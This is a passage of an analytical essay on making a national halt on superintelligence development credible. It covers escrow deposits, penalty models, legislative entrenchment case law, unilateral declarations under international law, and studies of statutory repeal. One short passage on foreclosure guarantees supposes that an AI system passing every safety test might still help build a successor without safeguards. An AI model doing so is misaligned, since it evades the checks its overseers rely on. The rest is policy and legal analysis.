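- If the United States gets its deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and break its promise the next day.
- It is hard to know how large the deposit should be, and a politically acceptable sum may mean little to a country that AI has made much richer.
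- A country strong enough to trample its adversaries might also be able to take its deposit back by force.

One suggested asset is computing power. The United States could keep AI chips in a jurisdiction it had little control over and use them remotely, so the deposit could stay there indefinitely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

Patell and Guest also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", actions that make it difficult or impossible to break the promise later. For example, a country might build only AI systems that can't design decisive weapons or that refuse to do so. But developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and adversaries would struggle to confirm that the country had no secret systems. A system that passed every test might also help build a successor without the safeguards.

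They acknowledge that the United States is very unlikely to accept escrow or similar measures today. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) argues, largely from Cold War crises, that such reluctance is normal. He argues that states prefer flexible commitments to tying their hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. A release condition gives a halt law some of that flexibility. Legislators who support the law for that reason may be unwilling to add a large deposit.

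### Which conclusions apply to a halt

If every country keeps to a halt, the power shift never happens. A still trades, borrows and needs allies, so other countries can punish it and its deposit keeps its value. If A repeals its law, it still has to build superintelligence, and B can respond in the meantime.

The power-shift problem returns if A expects to win the race after repealing its law. Let T = 50, and suppose A wins with probability w and otherwise ends up in a shared race worth 1. If A pays the penalty in either case, it keeps the law when

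R ≥ 50w + (1 - w) - 3.

With w = 0.2 the required penalty is 7.8, compared with 47 if A were certain to win. If winning would let A escape the penalty, perhaps by seizing its deposit, A would pay only if it failed. The required penalty would then be 9.75 when w = 0.2, but 421 when w = 0.9, because A would expect to pay only one time in ten. Penalties can therefore protect a halt when a breakout would probably fail, but they are almost useless when it would probably succeed. Faster detection would help by lowering w, whereas steady growth in computing power would raise it.

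The type-shift problem also applies, with little change, to a halt, which might have to last through many elections. In Patell and Guest's model, the adversary refrains from war only if the chance of a restrained government turning aggressive is at most c/V, where c is what the adversary would lose by going to war and V is what it would lose by being trampled. With invented values of 10 for c and 50 for V, the limit is 20 percent.

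That calculation assumes that a government that turned aggressive would break the promise despite the penalty. A large enough penalty would restrain that government too. Drafters of a halt law should therefore set the penalty for revoking it high enough to deter the most tempted government likely to take office during the halt, which may be much more tempted than their own.

Sunk costs may be more informative for a halt than for the promise Patell and Guest study, because a sincere government may gain more from a shared halt than an insincere one gains by cheating. Audience costs may also be larger, because a leader who broke that promise by trampling other countries would mainly harm foreigners, while a leader who dropped a halt would also expose A's own citizens to a technology their legislature had judged too dangerous to build.

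A halt is simpler to verify in one respect, because B doesn't have to judge how a finished superintelligence would behave. B still has to check that A has no secret data centres and that the AI systems A's law permits are below the agreed limit. But a halt does not completely rule out later development, since a country that has closed a data centre can build another.

### When rivals are uncertain

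Patell and Guest are more optimistic when the adversary doubts that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that the United States would use it against others. Such an adversary needs less reassurance, because the promise only has to make it confident enough not to attack. If the adversary expects to catch up, the promise also only has to last until it does.

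The same can happen in the halt game. Suppose the revocation cost is 10, and B thinks there is a 70 percent chance that A's T is 5 and a 30 percent chance that it is 50. The cost is large enough to make A keep the law only if T is 5, so B expects A to keep it with probability 0.7. B needs a probability of only one third in the original game, so it halts, even though the revocation cost is far below the 47 needed to cover the worst case. The more vulnerable B needs about 91 percent and would still race. Martin cites a finding that allies break their commitments about 25 percent of the time in war. A halt law that was kept about 75 percent of the time would be reliable enough for the original B but not for the more vulnerable one.

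Two sides that are uncertain about each other's aims can also have more incentive to behave honestly and can signal more credibly. Haynes and Yoder find this in *Offsetting Uncertainty*, which models issues where the other side's preferences determine what counts as cooperation. One plausible reason is that a deceiver doesn't know which behaviour to imitate. This helps little with the halt itself, since A knows that B wants A to stop. It may help more with terms such as joint safety research, which B might regard either as cooperation or as a way to spy.

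## Whether a legislature can legally bind its successors

If A's legislature could make the Halt Act impossible to repeal, B would not need to ask how much A stood to lose by repealing it. Legislatures have tried to pass such laws, and British and American courts have generally refused to hold later legislatures to them. But courts have sometimes enforced rules about how a legislature must repeal a law, and they have made governments pay when a new law broke a contract. A repeal that is valid under domestic law can also breach an obligation to another state under international law.

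### The British rule

British courts treat Parliament as sovereign, which means it can make or repeal any law and no court can strike down its acts. On the orthodox view, Parliament can't bind its successors, because a Parliament that had to obey an earlier one would not be sovereign.

Courts applied this rule in two slum-clearance cases in the 1930s. A 1919 act set terms for compensating people whose land the state took, and provided that inconsistent provisions elsewhere would have no effect. The Housing Act 1925 then set different terms for slum land. Landowners argued that the 1919 terms still applied, but the judges applied the 1925 act in both *Vauxhall Estates v Liverpool Corporation* (1932) and *Ellen Street Estates v Minister of Health* (1934). In the second case, Lord Justice Maugham said that Parliament cannot "bind itself as to the form of subsequent legislation", a statement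 the Divisional Court quoted in *Thoburn v Sunderland City Council* (2003).

Under the doctrine of implied repeal, a later act prevails over an earlier one if no reading can reconcile them, even if the later act never mentions the earlier one. A halt law could end this way by accident. Suppose A had Britain's constitution and, some years into the halt, passed an act to promote industry that entitled licensed companies to train AI systems of any size. That act could override the halt without any debate about B or C.

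In *Thoburn*, Lord Justice Laws made an exception to implied repeal. Thoburn was a trader whose scales weighed in pounds, but by 2000 regulations that carried out a European directive required traders to sell loose goods by the kilogram. He argued that a 1985 act allowing both units had impliedly repealed part of the European Communities Act 1972, which gave ministers the power to make such regulations. Laws found no conflict between the two acts. He added that the 1972 act was in any case a "constitutional statute", which Parliament can repeal only by express words or by words so specific that its intention is beyond doubt.

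Lord Justice Laws defined a constitutional statute as one that governs the relationship between citizen and state in some general way, or that enlarges or reduces fundamental rights. His examples include Magna Carta and the Human Rights Act 1998. A ban on one kind of research probably doesn't qualify, however important the research is. Its connection with other countries wouldn't protect it from implied repeal either. The Divisional Court accepted that Parliament can impliedly repeal even an act that implements a treaty, citing a 1962 case about a tax agreement with Ireland.

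Constitutional status would protect the Halt Act only against accidental repeal, since a Parliament that wanted to race could repeal it expressly. Even that protection may be weaker than Laws suggested. In a later case about Northern Ireland's trading rules after Brexit, the appellants argued that the Acts of Union were constitutional statutes, so Parliament could not override the equal trading rights in them without express words. The legal commentator Green (2023) reports that the UK Supreme Court was unimpressed by this argument.

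### Protecting a law by procedure

A legislature that can't forbid repeal might still require a harder procedure for it, such as a referendum or a two-thirds vote. Lawyers call this a manner-and-form requirement. The best-known example comes from New South Wales, Australia.

In 1929 the New South Wales legislature added section 7A to the state's constitution. It provided that no bill to abolish the upper house, or to repeal section 7A itself, could go to the governor for royal assent until a majority of voters had approved it. A new government sought to abolish both, and by the end of 1930 both houses had passed bills to do so without a referendum on either. Members of the upper house sued. They won by three judges to two in the High Court of Australia, in *Attorney-General (N.S.W.) v Trethowan* (1931), and again on appeal to the Privy Council in London, in *Attorney-General for New South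 Wales v Trethowan* (1932).

Section 7A worked partly because its restrictions also applied to its own repeal. Queensland had earlier required a two-thirds majority to alter its upper house, but not to repeal that requirement. In 1908 its legislature repealed the requirement by an ordinary vote and could then alter the upper house without a two-thirds majority.

The New South Wales legislature, however, bound itself with the help of a British statute. The Colonial Laws Validity Act, which the British Parliament passed in 1865, let colonial legislatures change their own constitution, powers and procedure, provided they followed whatever "manner and form" existing law required. The Privy Council based its answer entirely on that act. Rich, one of the Australian judges, wrote that the state's legislature was not sovereign and that no analogy with the British Parliament was possible. The legal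 scholar Loveland calls the Privy Council's judgment superficial and counts only three pages of reasoning in it.

The 1865 act also covered only laws about the legislature itself. A ban on AI research is not such a law, so a referendum requirement copied from section 7A might not have protected the ban even in New South Wales. But Rich also suggested a broader basis for his decision, that the voters had become part of the legislature for this one purpose. If so, a legislature could perhaps add the voters to itself for other subjects too.

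Robert Heffron, who became premier in 1959, revived the plan to abolish the upper house. The law firm Allens, which acted for Heffron's opponents, recounts in its history that they challenged the bill in court and lost. But section 7A still required the government to hold a referendum. Voters rejected abolition in 1961, and the upper house still sits today.

Nobody knows whether a British court would enforce such a requirement against Parliament. Justice Dixon considered the question in the High Court of Australia. He wrote that if a British act required a referendum for its own repeal, it would be unlawful to present a repeal bill for royal assent without one, and a court asked before assent would have to say so. If the monarch assented anyway, a court might have to decide whether Parliament had really exercised its power in the required way, but Dixon left that harder question open.

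The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, returned to the question in *Jackson v Attorney General* (2005). Supporters of fox-hunting challenged the Hunting Act 2004, which had become law without the consent of Parliament's upper chamber. All nine judges rejected the challenge, but several commented on wider questions. Lord Steyn said Parliament could redefine itself for a particular purpose, for example by requiring a two-thirds majority, and that such a requirement "could not be disregarded". Lady Hale thought Parliament might be able to require a special majority or a referendum for certain measures.

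Lord Bingham's remarks support the opposite view. According to a UK Parliament library note, he thought that even if the statute at issue had forbidden its own amendment, the prohibition could not have limited a later Parliament. Bingham and Steyn could both be right if Parliament can regulate repeal but not forbid it. Yet requiring a 95 percent majority would in practice forbid repeal, and no court has decided when a regulation becomes a prohibition. None of these remarks was necessary to the decision, so they don't bind later courts. Parliament has also got round a two-thirds requirement, in the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011, by passing an ordinary act.

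### The American rule

American courts can strike down acts of Congress that violate the Constitution, so Congress is not sovereign in the British sense, but the rule about successors is much the same. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Chief Justice John Marshall agreed that one legislature can't reduce the powers of a later one where general laws are concerned. The case also contains the main exception to that rule. Georgia's legislature had sold land cheaply after widespread bribery, and the next legislature cancelled the sale. Marshall held that the new legislature could not take the land back, because the buyers already owned it under a completed grant.

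Words such as "permanently" have not stopped later legislatures from changing course. Ohio "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat, then moved the seat elsewhere, and the Supreme Court allowed the move in *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879). Congress "perpetually dedicated" land in Washington as Rock Creek Park and later approved a fire station there. Neighbouring landowners objected and lost in *Reichelderfer v. Quinn* (1932), where the Court said that the will of one Congress does not impose itself on later ones. Vermeule and Posner point out that the Court interpreted the statute in a way that avoided a direct ruling on entrenchment.

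A more modest device is a clause requiring any repeal to be express, like the one in an American bill for an AI moratorium. Such clauses carry little force. Under an 1871 law, a later reduction in a penalty doesn't apply to people who have already committed the offence unless the later law expressly provides for it. Edward Dorsey sold 5.5 grams of crack cocaine in 2008. Congress reduced the mandatory sentences for crack in 2010, shortly before a judge sentenced him, without expressly stating whether the reduction applied to people in his position.

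In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the defendant should benefit from the 2010 law, because a later Congress is free to exempt its own statute from an earlier one, expressly or by implication. The four dissenters doubted that the 2010 law implied any exemption, but they did not think the 1871 law could bind Congress. An express-repeal clause in the Halt Act would therefore encourage courts to look for clear evidence before finding a repeal. That would help prevent accidental repeal through careless drafting, but it would not stop a majority that had decided to race.

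Turning the halt into a treaty wouldn't prevent a valid repeal either. In 1888, despite its treaties with China, the United States cancelled the certificates that allowed Chinese workers to return from trips abroad. Chae Chan Ping, who had lived in California for years, held one and was already sailing back when Congress acted. The Supreme Court upheld his exclusion the next year, because American courts apply a statute over an earlier treaty that conflicts with it.

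The Constitution gives American statutes some protection. To repeal the Halt Act, Congress would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. A president who favoured the halt could block repeal by an ordinary majority. That protection would last only until an election produced a president and a Congress who both wanted to end the halt.

### When the government has to pay

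A legislature can change the law even when this breaks the government's contracts, but the government may then owe damages. When many American savings banks were failing in the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthier institutions to take them over by agreeing to let the buyers count an intangible accounting asset towards their legally required capital. Congress sharply restricted this treatment in 1989, which left several buyers short of capital. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and was liable for damages, but the 1989 law stayed in force.

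Vermeule and Posner mistakenly describe *Winstar* as a case about the Constitution's Contracts Clause. The clause restrains only the states, and the Court treated the claim as one for breach of contract. The difference matters for a halt law. A court can refuse to apply a state law that violates the Contracts Clause, but under *Winstar* Congress can still repeal a law, and the government owes damages if the repeal breaches a contract.

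A legislature can delete a compensation clause from a statute more easily than it can cancel a contract. In *Lynch v. United States* (1934), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not simply cancel insurance policies the government had sold to soldiers, because the Constitution protected the policies as property. But the Court added that Congress could withdraw permission to sue the government. A later Congress might therefore leave contractors with valid claims that they could not bring in court.

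Two doctrines also limit what the government owes. Courts won't read a contract as surrendering a sovereign power unless it does so in unmistakable terms, and the government is generally not liable as a contractor when a public and general law incidentally disrupts its contracts. The leading opinion in *Winstar* found that the first doctrine didn't protect the government because paying damages left Congress free to legislate, and that the second didn't because the 1989 law was aimed largely at the government's own promises. Repealing a national ban on superintelligence looks more like a general law. A contractor would have a much better claim if its contract specifically promised payment if the ban were repealed.

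B could not bring such a claim based on the Halt Act alone, because American courts presume that a statute states a policy and does not offer a contract, and B would have signed nothing. Only those with separate agreements would have claims, such as a company that A had paid to convert a data centre to other work. Their claims could still make B a little safer by adding to A's revocation cost.

### The case for letting legislatures bind each other

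Vermeule and Posner want American courts and legislatures to abandon the rule that a legislature cannot bind its successors. They first consider whether entrenchment is possible. Suppose a law bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds majority to lift the ban. A simple majority could repeal the two-thirds requirement and then lift the ban. Queensland's legislature used this two-step method in 1908. A second provision protecting the two-thirds requirement would need a third to protect it, and so on. Their solution is a requirement that covers both the ban and itself, which is how section 7A worked in New South Wales.

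They then argue that entrenchment is useful. A lender might charge a government less interest if a later government needed a supermajority to repudiate the debt. They also consider a Congress that wants to convince foreign adversaries that the country will stay strong. It could station troops abroad, knowing that later governments would find them politically hard to withdraw, or it could pass a large military budget that only a two-thirds majority could cut. Later majorities might dislike both measures but prefer the budget. The same reasoning would favour an entrenched halt over destroying data centres, if B found the two equally convincing.

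They argue that nothing in the Constitution's text forbids entrenchment. The Constitution lists the powers of Congress and specific limits on them, including some old common-law principles such as the ban on retroactive criminal laws, but it does not list the rule against binding successors. They also argue that entrenchment treats legislatures equally, since each would have the same power to bind those that followed. Finally, they compare entrenchment to a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date. They ask why one Congress may decide that a law will end unless a later Congress acts, but may not decide that a law will continue even if a later Congress objects.

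Vermeule and Posner have some historical support. The acts that united England with Scotland in 1706 and Britain with Ireland in 1800 purported to bind later Parliaments. Defenders of the orthodox rule stress that Parliament eventually disregarded parts of both acts. Vermeule and Posner answer that the acts had by then lasted longer than many constitutions.

Stewart Sterk's *Retrenchment on Entrenchment* (2003) and Roberts and Chemerinsky's *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (2003) defended the rule against entrenchment. The best argument for the rule is that entrenchment would bypass the Constitution's own procedures. The Constitution specifies when Congress needs more than a majority, for instance to override a veto, and it lets Congress and the states bind future majorities by amending it. An amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states. If 51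 senators and a narrow House majority could entrench an ordinary statute with the president's signature, they would get much of the effect of an amendment without the broad agreement it requires. They might do this just before an election they expected to lose, and voters could not then undo it by electing a simple majority to repeal the statute.

Vermeule and Posner are right that entrenchment is logically possible, and the New South Wales example shows that a court can enforce it. They are also right that it has value as a commitment, but as *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* (Gilbert 2019) explains, entrenchment lets people rely on the law but also frustrates democratic majorities. Vermeule and Posner's comparison with sunset clauses is less persuasive. A later majority can pass an expired law again, but it has no lawful way to act against an entrenched one. They reply that this objection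 assumes the right to act by majority, which is the point in dispute. But the Constitution sets out how each Congress makes law, and it has no provision for an earlier Congress to add steps. The defenders of the rule against entrenchment have the stronger constitutional argument, and the Supreme Court restated the rule in *Dorsey* ten years after the debate began.

Even if Vermeule and Posner had won the argument, B would gain less than one might expect. They take no position on whether courts should enforce an entrenched statute against a later legislature. In their view, a Congress that broke such a statute would be acting illegally, but possibly nobody could stop it. They also concede that a legislature could try to evade the bicycle ban without repealing it, by reclassifying newer bicycles as "shmicycles" or ordering the park police to concentrate on litter. A's legislature could similarly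 narrow its definition of superintelligence or order its inspectors to look elsewhere. Vermeule and Posner note that legal interpreters deal with such evasion all the time. That is a good answer, but it reassures B only if those interpreters are independent of A's legislature.

### Public promises under international law

States usually bind themselves to each other by treaty, but a state can also bind itself by a public declaration that nobody else signs. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' main court, established this in the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974. Australia and New Zealand had asked it to stop French atmospheric nuclear tests over the South Pacific. France refused to take part, but during 1974 its president and ministers announced in communiqués, press conferences and a speech at the United Nations that the tests that summer would be its last in the atmosphere.

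The Court held that these statements bound France. It reasoned that a state's public declaration creates a legal obligation if the state intends to be bound by it, even if the state gets nothing in return and no other state accepts the declaration. It also held that the statements did not implicitly leave France free to reconsider arbitrarily. Since France now had a duty to stop, the Court found nothing left to decide.

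The obligation did not cover underground tests. France resumed them in 1995, and New Zealand returned to the Court, which dismissed its request because the 1974 judgment concerned only tests in the atmosphere. A halt declaration that named one method of building superintelligence might likewise leave other methods open.

In 2006 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out guiding principles for unilateral declarations that can legally bind a state. To be binding, a declaration must be public, clear and specific, show that the state intends to be bound, and come from someone with authority to bind it. If the declaration's scope is in doubt, it is read narrowly. The state can't revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on any terms in the declaration about revocation, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances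 have changed fundamentally.

### Whether the Halt Act would count

The Halt Act is public, and could be specific enough if well drafted. It is less clear who is speaking for the state. Under the Commission's principles, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind a state, and other representatives can do so within their own fields. The principles don't mention legislatures. A president who signs the Halt Act is completing a domestic procedure, which is different from giving B an assurance.

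A trade dispute shows how the executive can fill this gap. In 1999 a World Trade Organization panel examined an American statute that appeared to let the United States impose trade sanctions before the organisation had ruled on a dispute. The panel thought the statute's wording would normally break the organisation's rules, but it accepted the statute because the American executive had officially undertaken to use it only in ways the rules allowed. The panel warned that its finding would no longer hold if the United States withdrew the undertaking.

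Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal by a domestic law in 1956. In 1957 it issued a separate declaration about how it would run the canal, which it registered with the United Nations as an international instrument. If A's foreign minister made a comparable declaration about the Halt Act, B would have a much stronger case than with the act alone.

Intent is the hardest test for the statute alone to meet. The Halt Act restricts what people in A may do. It mentions B and C only to define when the ban applies, much as a farm-support law might mention rainfall. B could argue that the condition makes sense only as an invitation, since A plainly hoped that B would read it and respond. A could reply that a legislature can respond to events abroad without promising foreigners anything.

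The ICJ's decision in a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali supports A's reply. In 1975 Mali's president had told a journalist that his country would accept a mediation commission's findings even if they put the border through its capital. The Court found in 1986 that this was not a binding promise, because the two countries could easily have made a reciprocal agreement if they had wanted to be bound, but had not. France's position in 1974 was different because it was addressing the whole world and had no obvious treaty partner. A and B could in principle sign a treaty, so if A chose a statute because it did not want a treaty, that is evidence that it did not intend to be bound. The evidence is weaker if A chose a statute because treaty talks had broken down.

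If B persuaded a court that A intended to be bound, a release condition would help B's case. It states when A may resume, which implies that A may not resume for other reasons, and B's own halt would show that B had relied heavily on A's commitment. A would probably argue that everyone knows a legislature can repeal its statutes, but this would not be decisive, because France's government could also have changed its policy at home and the Court still treated its commitment as binding. A might have a stronger argument if circumstances had changed fundamentally, such as through a secret project in a fourth country. With a start condition, B would have no claim until the condition was met.

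If A repealed the law in breach of a binding declaration, it would commit an international wrong. A would owe B reparation and could not use its own domestic law as an excuse. B could respond with proportionate countermeasures, such as suspending some of its own obligations to A. But B might never get a judgment, because the ICJ can hear a case only if both states have consented in some form. Neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general jurisdiction.

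How well these legal obstacles deter A from repealing the law depends on the prize. In the original halt game, with T = 5, a loss of 2 is enough to deter A, and contractors' claims together with a public breach of international law might make up a good part of that. With T = 50 they would be trivial, since A could pay its contractors out of its winnings and ignore B's complaint. A compulsory referendum could help even then, because it would give B time to restart before A was free to race. Section 7A allowed no vote until at least two months after a bill had passed both houses. A government could avoid the delay only by defying its own courts or by cheating in secret while the law was still in force.

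## How often laws are repealed, and what happened to laws meant to last

Legislatures repeal few laws, even though most have no referendum requirement or other special protection. One reason is that a law's opponents have to get a repeal through the same procedure its supporters used to pass it.

### Why an ordinary law is hard to repeal

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) compares political systems by their capacity to change policy and calls veto points "veto players". Tsebelis later argued in the book *Veto Players* that policy is more stable when a system has more veto players or their views are further apart.

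Suppose Country A has a lower chamber, an upper chamber and a president. Limits on AI run from 0 (none) to 10 (a complete halt), and the current limit is 2. Each of the three prefers whichever policy is closer to its own position. The lower chamber wants 6, the upper chamber 7 and the president 9, so all three accept a bill that sets the limit at 7.

At the next election the lower chamber moves to 3. It would now rather return to 2 than keep 7, but the upper chamber and the president refuse. At the following election the upper chamber also moves to 3. Both chambers vote for repeal, and the president vetoes it. If the chambers lack the votes to override the veto, the law survives until a president who wants, say, 4 takes office. The law's opponents therefore need all three institutions to repeal it, although they needed only one to block it before it passed.

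If A had a single chamber whose majority also chose the government, the first of these elections would have been enough. Britain is close to this, because its upper chamber can usually only delay a bill, and New Zealand has no upper chamber. Other things being equal, B would therefore have more reason to trust the same halt law from the United States than from New Zealand, although the law would also be harder to pass in the United States.

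Veto points protect a law better against repeal than against weakening. Suppose the law sets a limit of 7 and repeal would return it to 2. If the new president wants 6 instead of 4, he or she would reject repeal but prefer a limit of 5.5 to the current 7, as would both chambers. A small change to a halt law's definition of what companies may build could let the race resume.

*Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, a paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, lists having many veto players as one arrangement that can make economic policy more credible. Levinson thinks explanations of this kind still leave unexplained why politicians don't override the institutions too.

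### How often Congress repeals its laws

No government publication lists the repeals that Congress has passed, so the political scientists Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead built a list from old newspapers and reference books. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (2015), they report 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 per two-year Congress.

They then used survival analysis, a method from medical research, to estimate what makes Congress repeal a law sooner. *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, their plain-language account of the results, lists tax laws among the most likely to be repealed and notes that Congress often repeals wartime laws soon after the war. Repeal also becomes more likely as elections remove members of the coalition that passed the law, and less likely when the House and Senate are far apart politically.

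The majority party had the largest effects on repeal, which was most common when that party was united and had just returned from a long time in the minority. For the Republicans who took over Congress in 1995, the model predicts that an increase of one standard deviation in unity would have roughly tripled the probability of repeal (a 208 percent increase). For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, greater unity made no difference. B should therefore worry more about the return to power of a united party that has opposed the halt for years than about an ordinary change of government in A.

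Ragusa and Birkhead extended this work in a 2020 book, *Congress in Reverse*. They classified every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years as a repeal, an amendment, a reauthorisation, an appropriation or a new law. Repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber, even after they allowed for other features of the bills. Ragusa explains in *Undoing Past Policies* that the sponsors of a new law can adjust it and trade votes until they have a majority, whereas a repeal offers little except a return to the old policy. By the time a repeal is proposed, the law may also have gained committed defenders, as Social Security did.

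An earlier study by Ragusa recorded when Congress formally repealed any provision of the landmark laws it passed from 1951 to 2006. According to LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010), a blog post in which Ragusa describes the study, the risk of repeal rose for about ten years after enactment and then fell steadily. Divided government in later years reduced the risk by an estimated 25 percent, though in the later book unified government is only a weak predictor of repeal.

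That study counted a law as repealed once it had lost a single provision, even if the rest stayed in force. Ragusa estimated in 2010 that the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, had a 52 to 69 percent chance of some repeal, depending on the coming elections. Congress repealed one provision the next year, a rule about tax forms for small purchases. But the act as a whole survived more than 70 repeal attempts in its first decade (Scheffler 2024). The difference between partial and full repeal would matter less for a halt law, which might have only one provision that B cared about.

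Studies also disagree about whether laws passed under divided government are more durable. Ragusa found that they are. Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* that laws from diverse coalitions are less durable than laws from strong, unified ones. But they studied amendments, which can strengthen a law as well as weaken it. Both results could be right if a broad coalition produces compromises that later Congresses keep adjusting but rarely want to repeal.

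Expectations about repeal can also affect compliance. According to the summary of a research grant for Maltzman's later work, reproduced in the database Grantome, rational people won't invest in complying with a law they expect Congress to rescind. If AI companies expected a halt to end within a few years, they would keep their research teams together and their data centres ready. That would make it cheaper to resume, and so make repeal more tempting.

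In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked the spending history of every domestic program the federal government set up between 1971 and 2003. They found that a program's chances of survival depend heavily on how much the party composition of Congress has changed since the program was created. This is a useful check on the repeal counts, because a legislature can end a program by cutting off its money without repealing the statute. It could do the same to AI regulation by leaving the law in force but not funding the regulator's inspectors.

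None of these studies gives a failure rate for a halt law, but a hypothetical rate shows how the risk of repeal adds up over a long halt. If the chance of repeal were 5 percent in each two-year Congress, the law would have a 0.95⁵, or 77 percent, chance of lasting ten years. That is more than enough for the original B in the halt game, who needed a probability of one third. The more vulnerable B needed about 91 percent, so the chance of repeal would have to be below 2 percent in each Congress.

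After the 2024 election, Ragusa judged that the Inflation Reduction Act, with its clean-energy subsidies, had a good chance of surviving the new Republican Congress. Eighteen House Republicans, whose districts had companies that benefited from the act, had asked their leader not to repeal its tax credits prematurely. In July 2025 Congress ended the credits for electric cars and cut short those for wind and solar power, while leaving other parts of the act in place. Having beneficiaries in Republican districts gave the law some protection, but much less than its supporters had hoped.

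### Whether a more demanding form makes a promise last

The United States can make an international agreement as a treaty, which needs two-thirds of the Senate, or as an executive agreement, which usually rests on ordinary legislation or the president's own powers. The two are equally binding under international law. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko compared how long each type lasted, using all 7,966 agreements reported in the government's register of treaties in force from 1982 to 2012. Treaties lasted significantly longer, even after adjusting for factors such as subject and partner country. Nyarko attributes this to the political difficulty of getting the Senate's consent, and concludes that a president who chooses a treaty signals a stronger commitment.

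If this were right, A could reassure B by adopting its halt through a harder procedure. But presidents don't assign agreements to procedures at random. Suppose 50 agreements are popular and 50 are contested, and that 90 percent of the popular ones and 50 percent of the contested ones last twenty years, whatever their form. If only the popular ones can win two-thirds of the Senate, and they all become treaties while the rest become executive agreements, then 90 percent of treaties will last twenty years and only 50 percent of executive agreements will, even though the form had no effect. Statistical controls help only if they capture what made the popular agreements popular. The studies of repeal have the same problem, because a law that needed a large majority to pass probably had fewer opponents from the start.

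Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, raises a different objection, that many executive agreements ended because the parties had planned it. For example, American food-aid agreements with Taiwan ran for short periods, and then the two governments negotiated new ones with different quantities. Nyarko's method counts each ending as a failure, although the cooperation continued.

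Koremenos argues that a limited term can make a commitment more credible when conditions are hard to predict. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 fixed each exporter's share of the market. Brazil wanted to lock in its large share, while African producers expected to grow. A limited term let both sides accept the quotas and keep to them, and governments revised the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Some agreements last indefinitely because they require little. AI is at least as hard to predict as the coffee market, so A and B might keep a series of five-year halts more reliably than a permanent one. But each renewal would also give them a chance to leave, and a law can lapse because its supporters fail to renew it, as the American ban on anti-satellite tests did in the 1980s.

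### Australia's carbon price

The statistics cover formal repeals, programs and agreements, but they give little evidence of how much abandoning a law hurt the politicians responsible. Individual cases are better evidence, and Australia's carbon price is a clear example of repeal by a new majority.

Julia Gillard's minority Labor government relied on the Greens and independents. Its carbon price passed the lower house in October 2011 by 74 votes to 72. It required several hundred large polluters to pay A$23 per tonne of greenhouse gas from July 2012. Opposition leader Tony Abbott had made what he called a "pledge in blood" to repeal it.

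Abbott won the September 2013 election, but Labor and the Greens could still block the carbon price's repeal in the Senate until newly elected senators took their seats the following July. The new Senate passed the repeal on 17 July 2014. The carbon price had lasted two years, and the Senate had delayed its repeal by about ten months.

Labor had taken two steps that might have made repeal expensive. The law made emission permits personal property, which critics saw as an attempt to expose a later government to compensation claims, and Australia had agreed with the European Union to link their carbon markets. But companies couldn't buy permits and save them for later until 2015, when a market price was due to replace the fixed one and the European link was due to begin. Abbott repealed the law before then.

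Labor had also cut income tax and raised pensions to compensate households for higher prices. Abbott kept the tax cuts and pension increases, so households had no financial reason to defend the carbon price. The carbon price had raised more than A$6 billion in its first year. His government gave up that revenue and budgeted A$2.55 billion to pay companies for cutting emissions instead. The repeal did little political damage to the government. Abbott's party replaced him in 2015, mainly for other reasons, and his coalition won the next two elections.

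The same Senate refused to abolish the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a public bank that Labor had set up alongside the carbon price. By 2014 the bank had borrowers, investments and a prospect of profit.

### Britain's fixed-term parliaments

The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 was a bargain between two parties that didn't trust each other. The Conservatives governed in coalition with the much smaller Liberal Democrats, who feared that Prime Minister David Cameron would call an election as soon as it suited him. The act set elections five years apart. An earlier election required either a lost confidence vote or the support of two-thirds of all members of the House of Commons, which meant 434 of 650.

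The coalition lasted its full term, so the act may have done what the Liberal Democrats wanted. But they fell from 57 seats to 8 in the 2015 election, and nobody else had much reason to defend it. In 2017 Theresa May asked for an early election and won the vote by 522 to 13, because the opposition didn't want to look afraid of one.

Boris Johnson had more trouble in 2019. Between early September and late October he asked the Commons three times for an election and never got more than 299 votes. The day after the third failure, his government introduced a short bill that set 12 December as the date of the next election. The bill needed only a simple majority and passed the Commons by 438 votes to 20. It became law two days later, eight years after the original act. Johnson won a majority of 80 seats in December, and Parliament repealed the original act in March 2022.

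The two-thirds rule constrained Johnson for as long as an ordinary majority was willing to uphold it. In September the opposition parties had a majority and wanted to prevent Britain from leaving the European Union without a deal, so they could also have defeated or amended a bill to get around the rule. By late October enough of them wanted an election, and the 438 votes would have satisfied even the two-thirds rule. A supermajority clause in a statute of this kind would give B little assurance once a simple majority in A had decided to race.

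### Laws that governments did not enforce

Canada's government never meant to carry out the Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act. Under the protocol, a climate treaty, Canada had promised to cut its average emissions from 2008 to 2012 to 6 percent below their 1990 level. By 2007 its emissions were about a quarter above the 1990 level. The Conservative prime minister, Stephen Harper, had a minority in Parliament, and the opposition parties passed the act against his wishes that June. It required the government to publish a plan for meeting the target and make the necessary regulations.

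The first plan came out two months later and showed that Canada would miss the target. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, sued. The Federal Court ruled in 2008 that it was up to Parliament, not judges, to decide whether the plan was adequate, and the group lost its appeal. Parliament could have brought the government down, but the opposition parties did not force an election over the climate.

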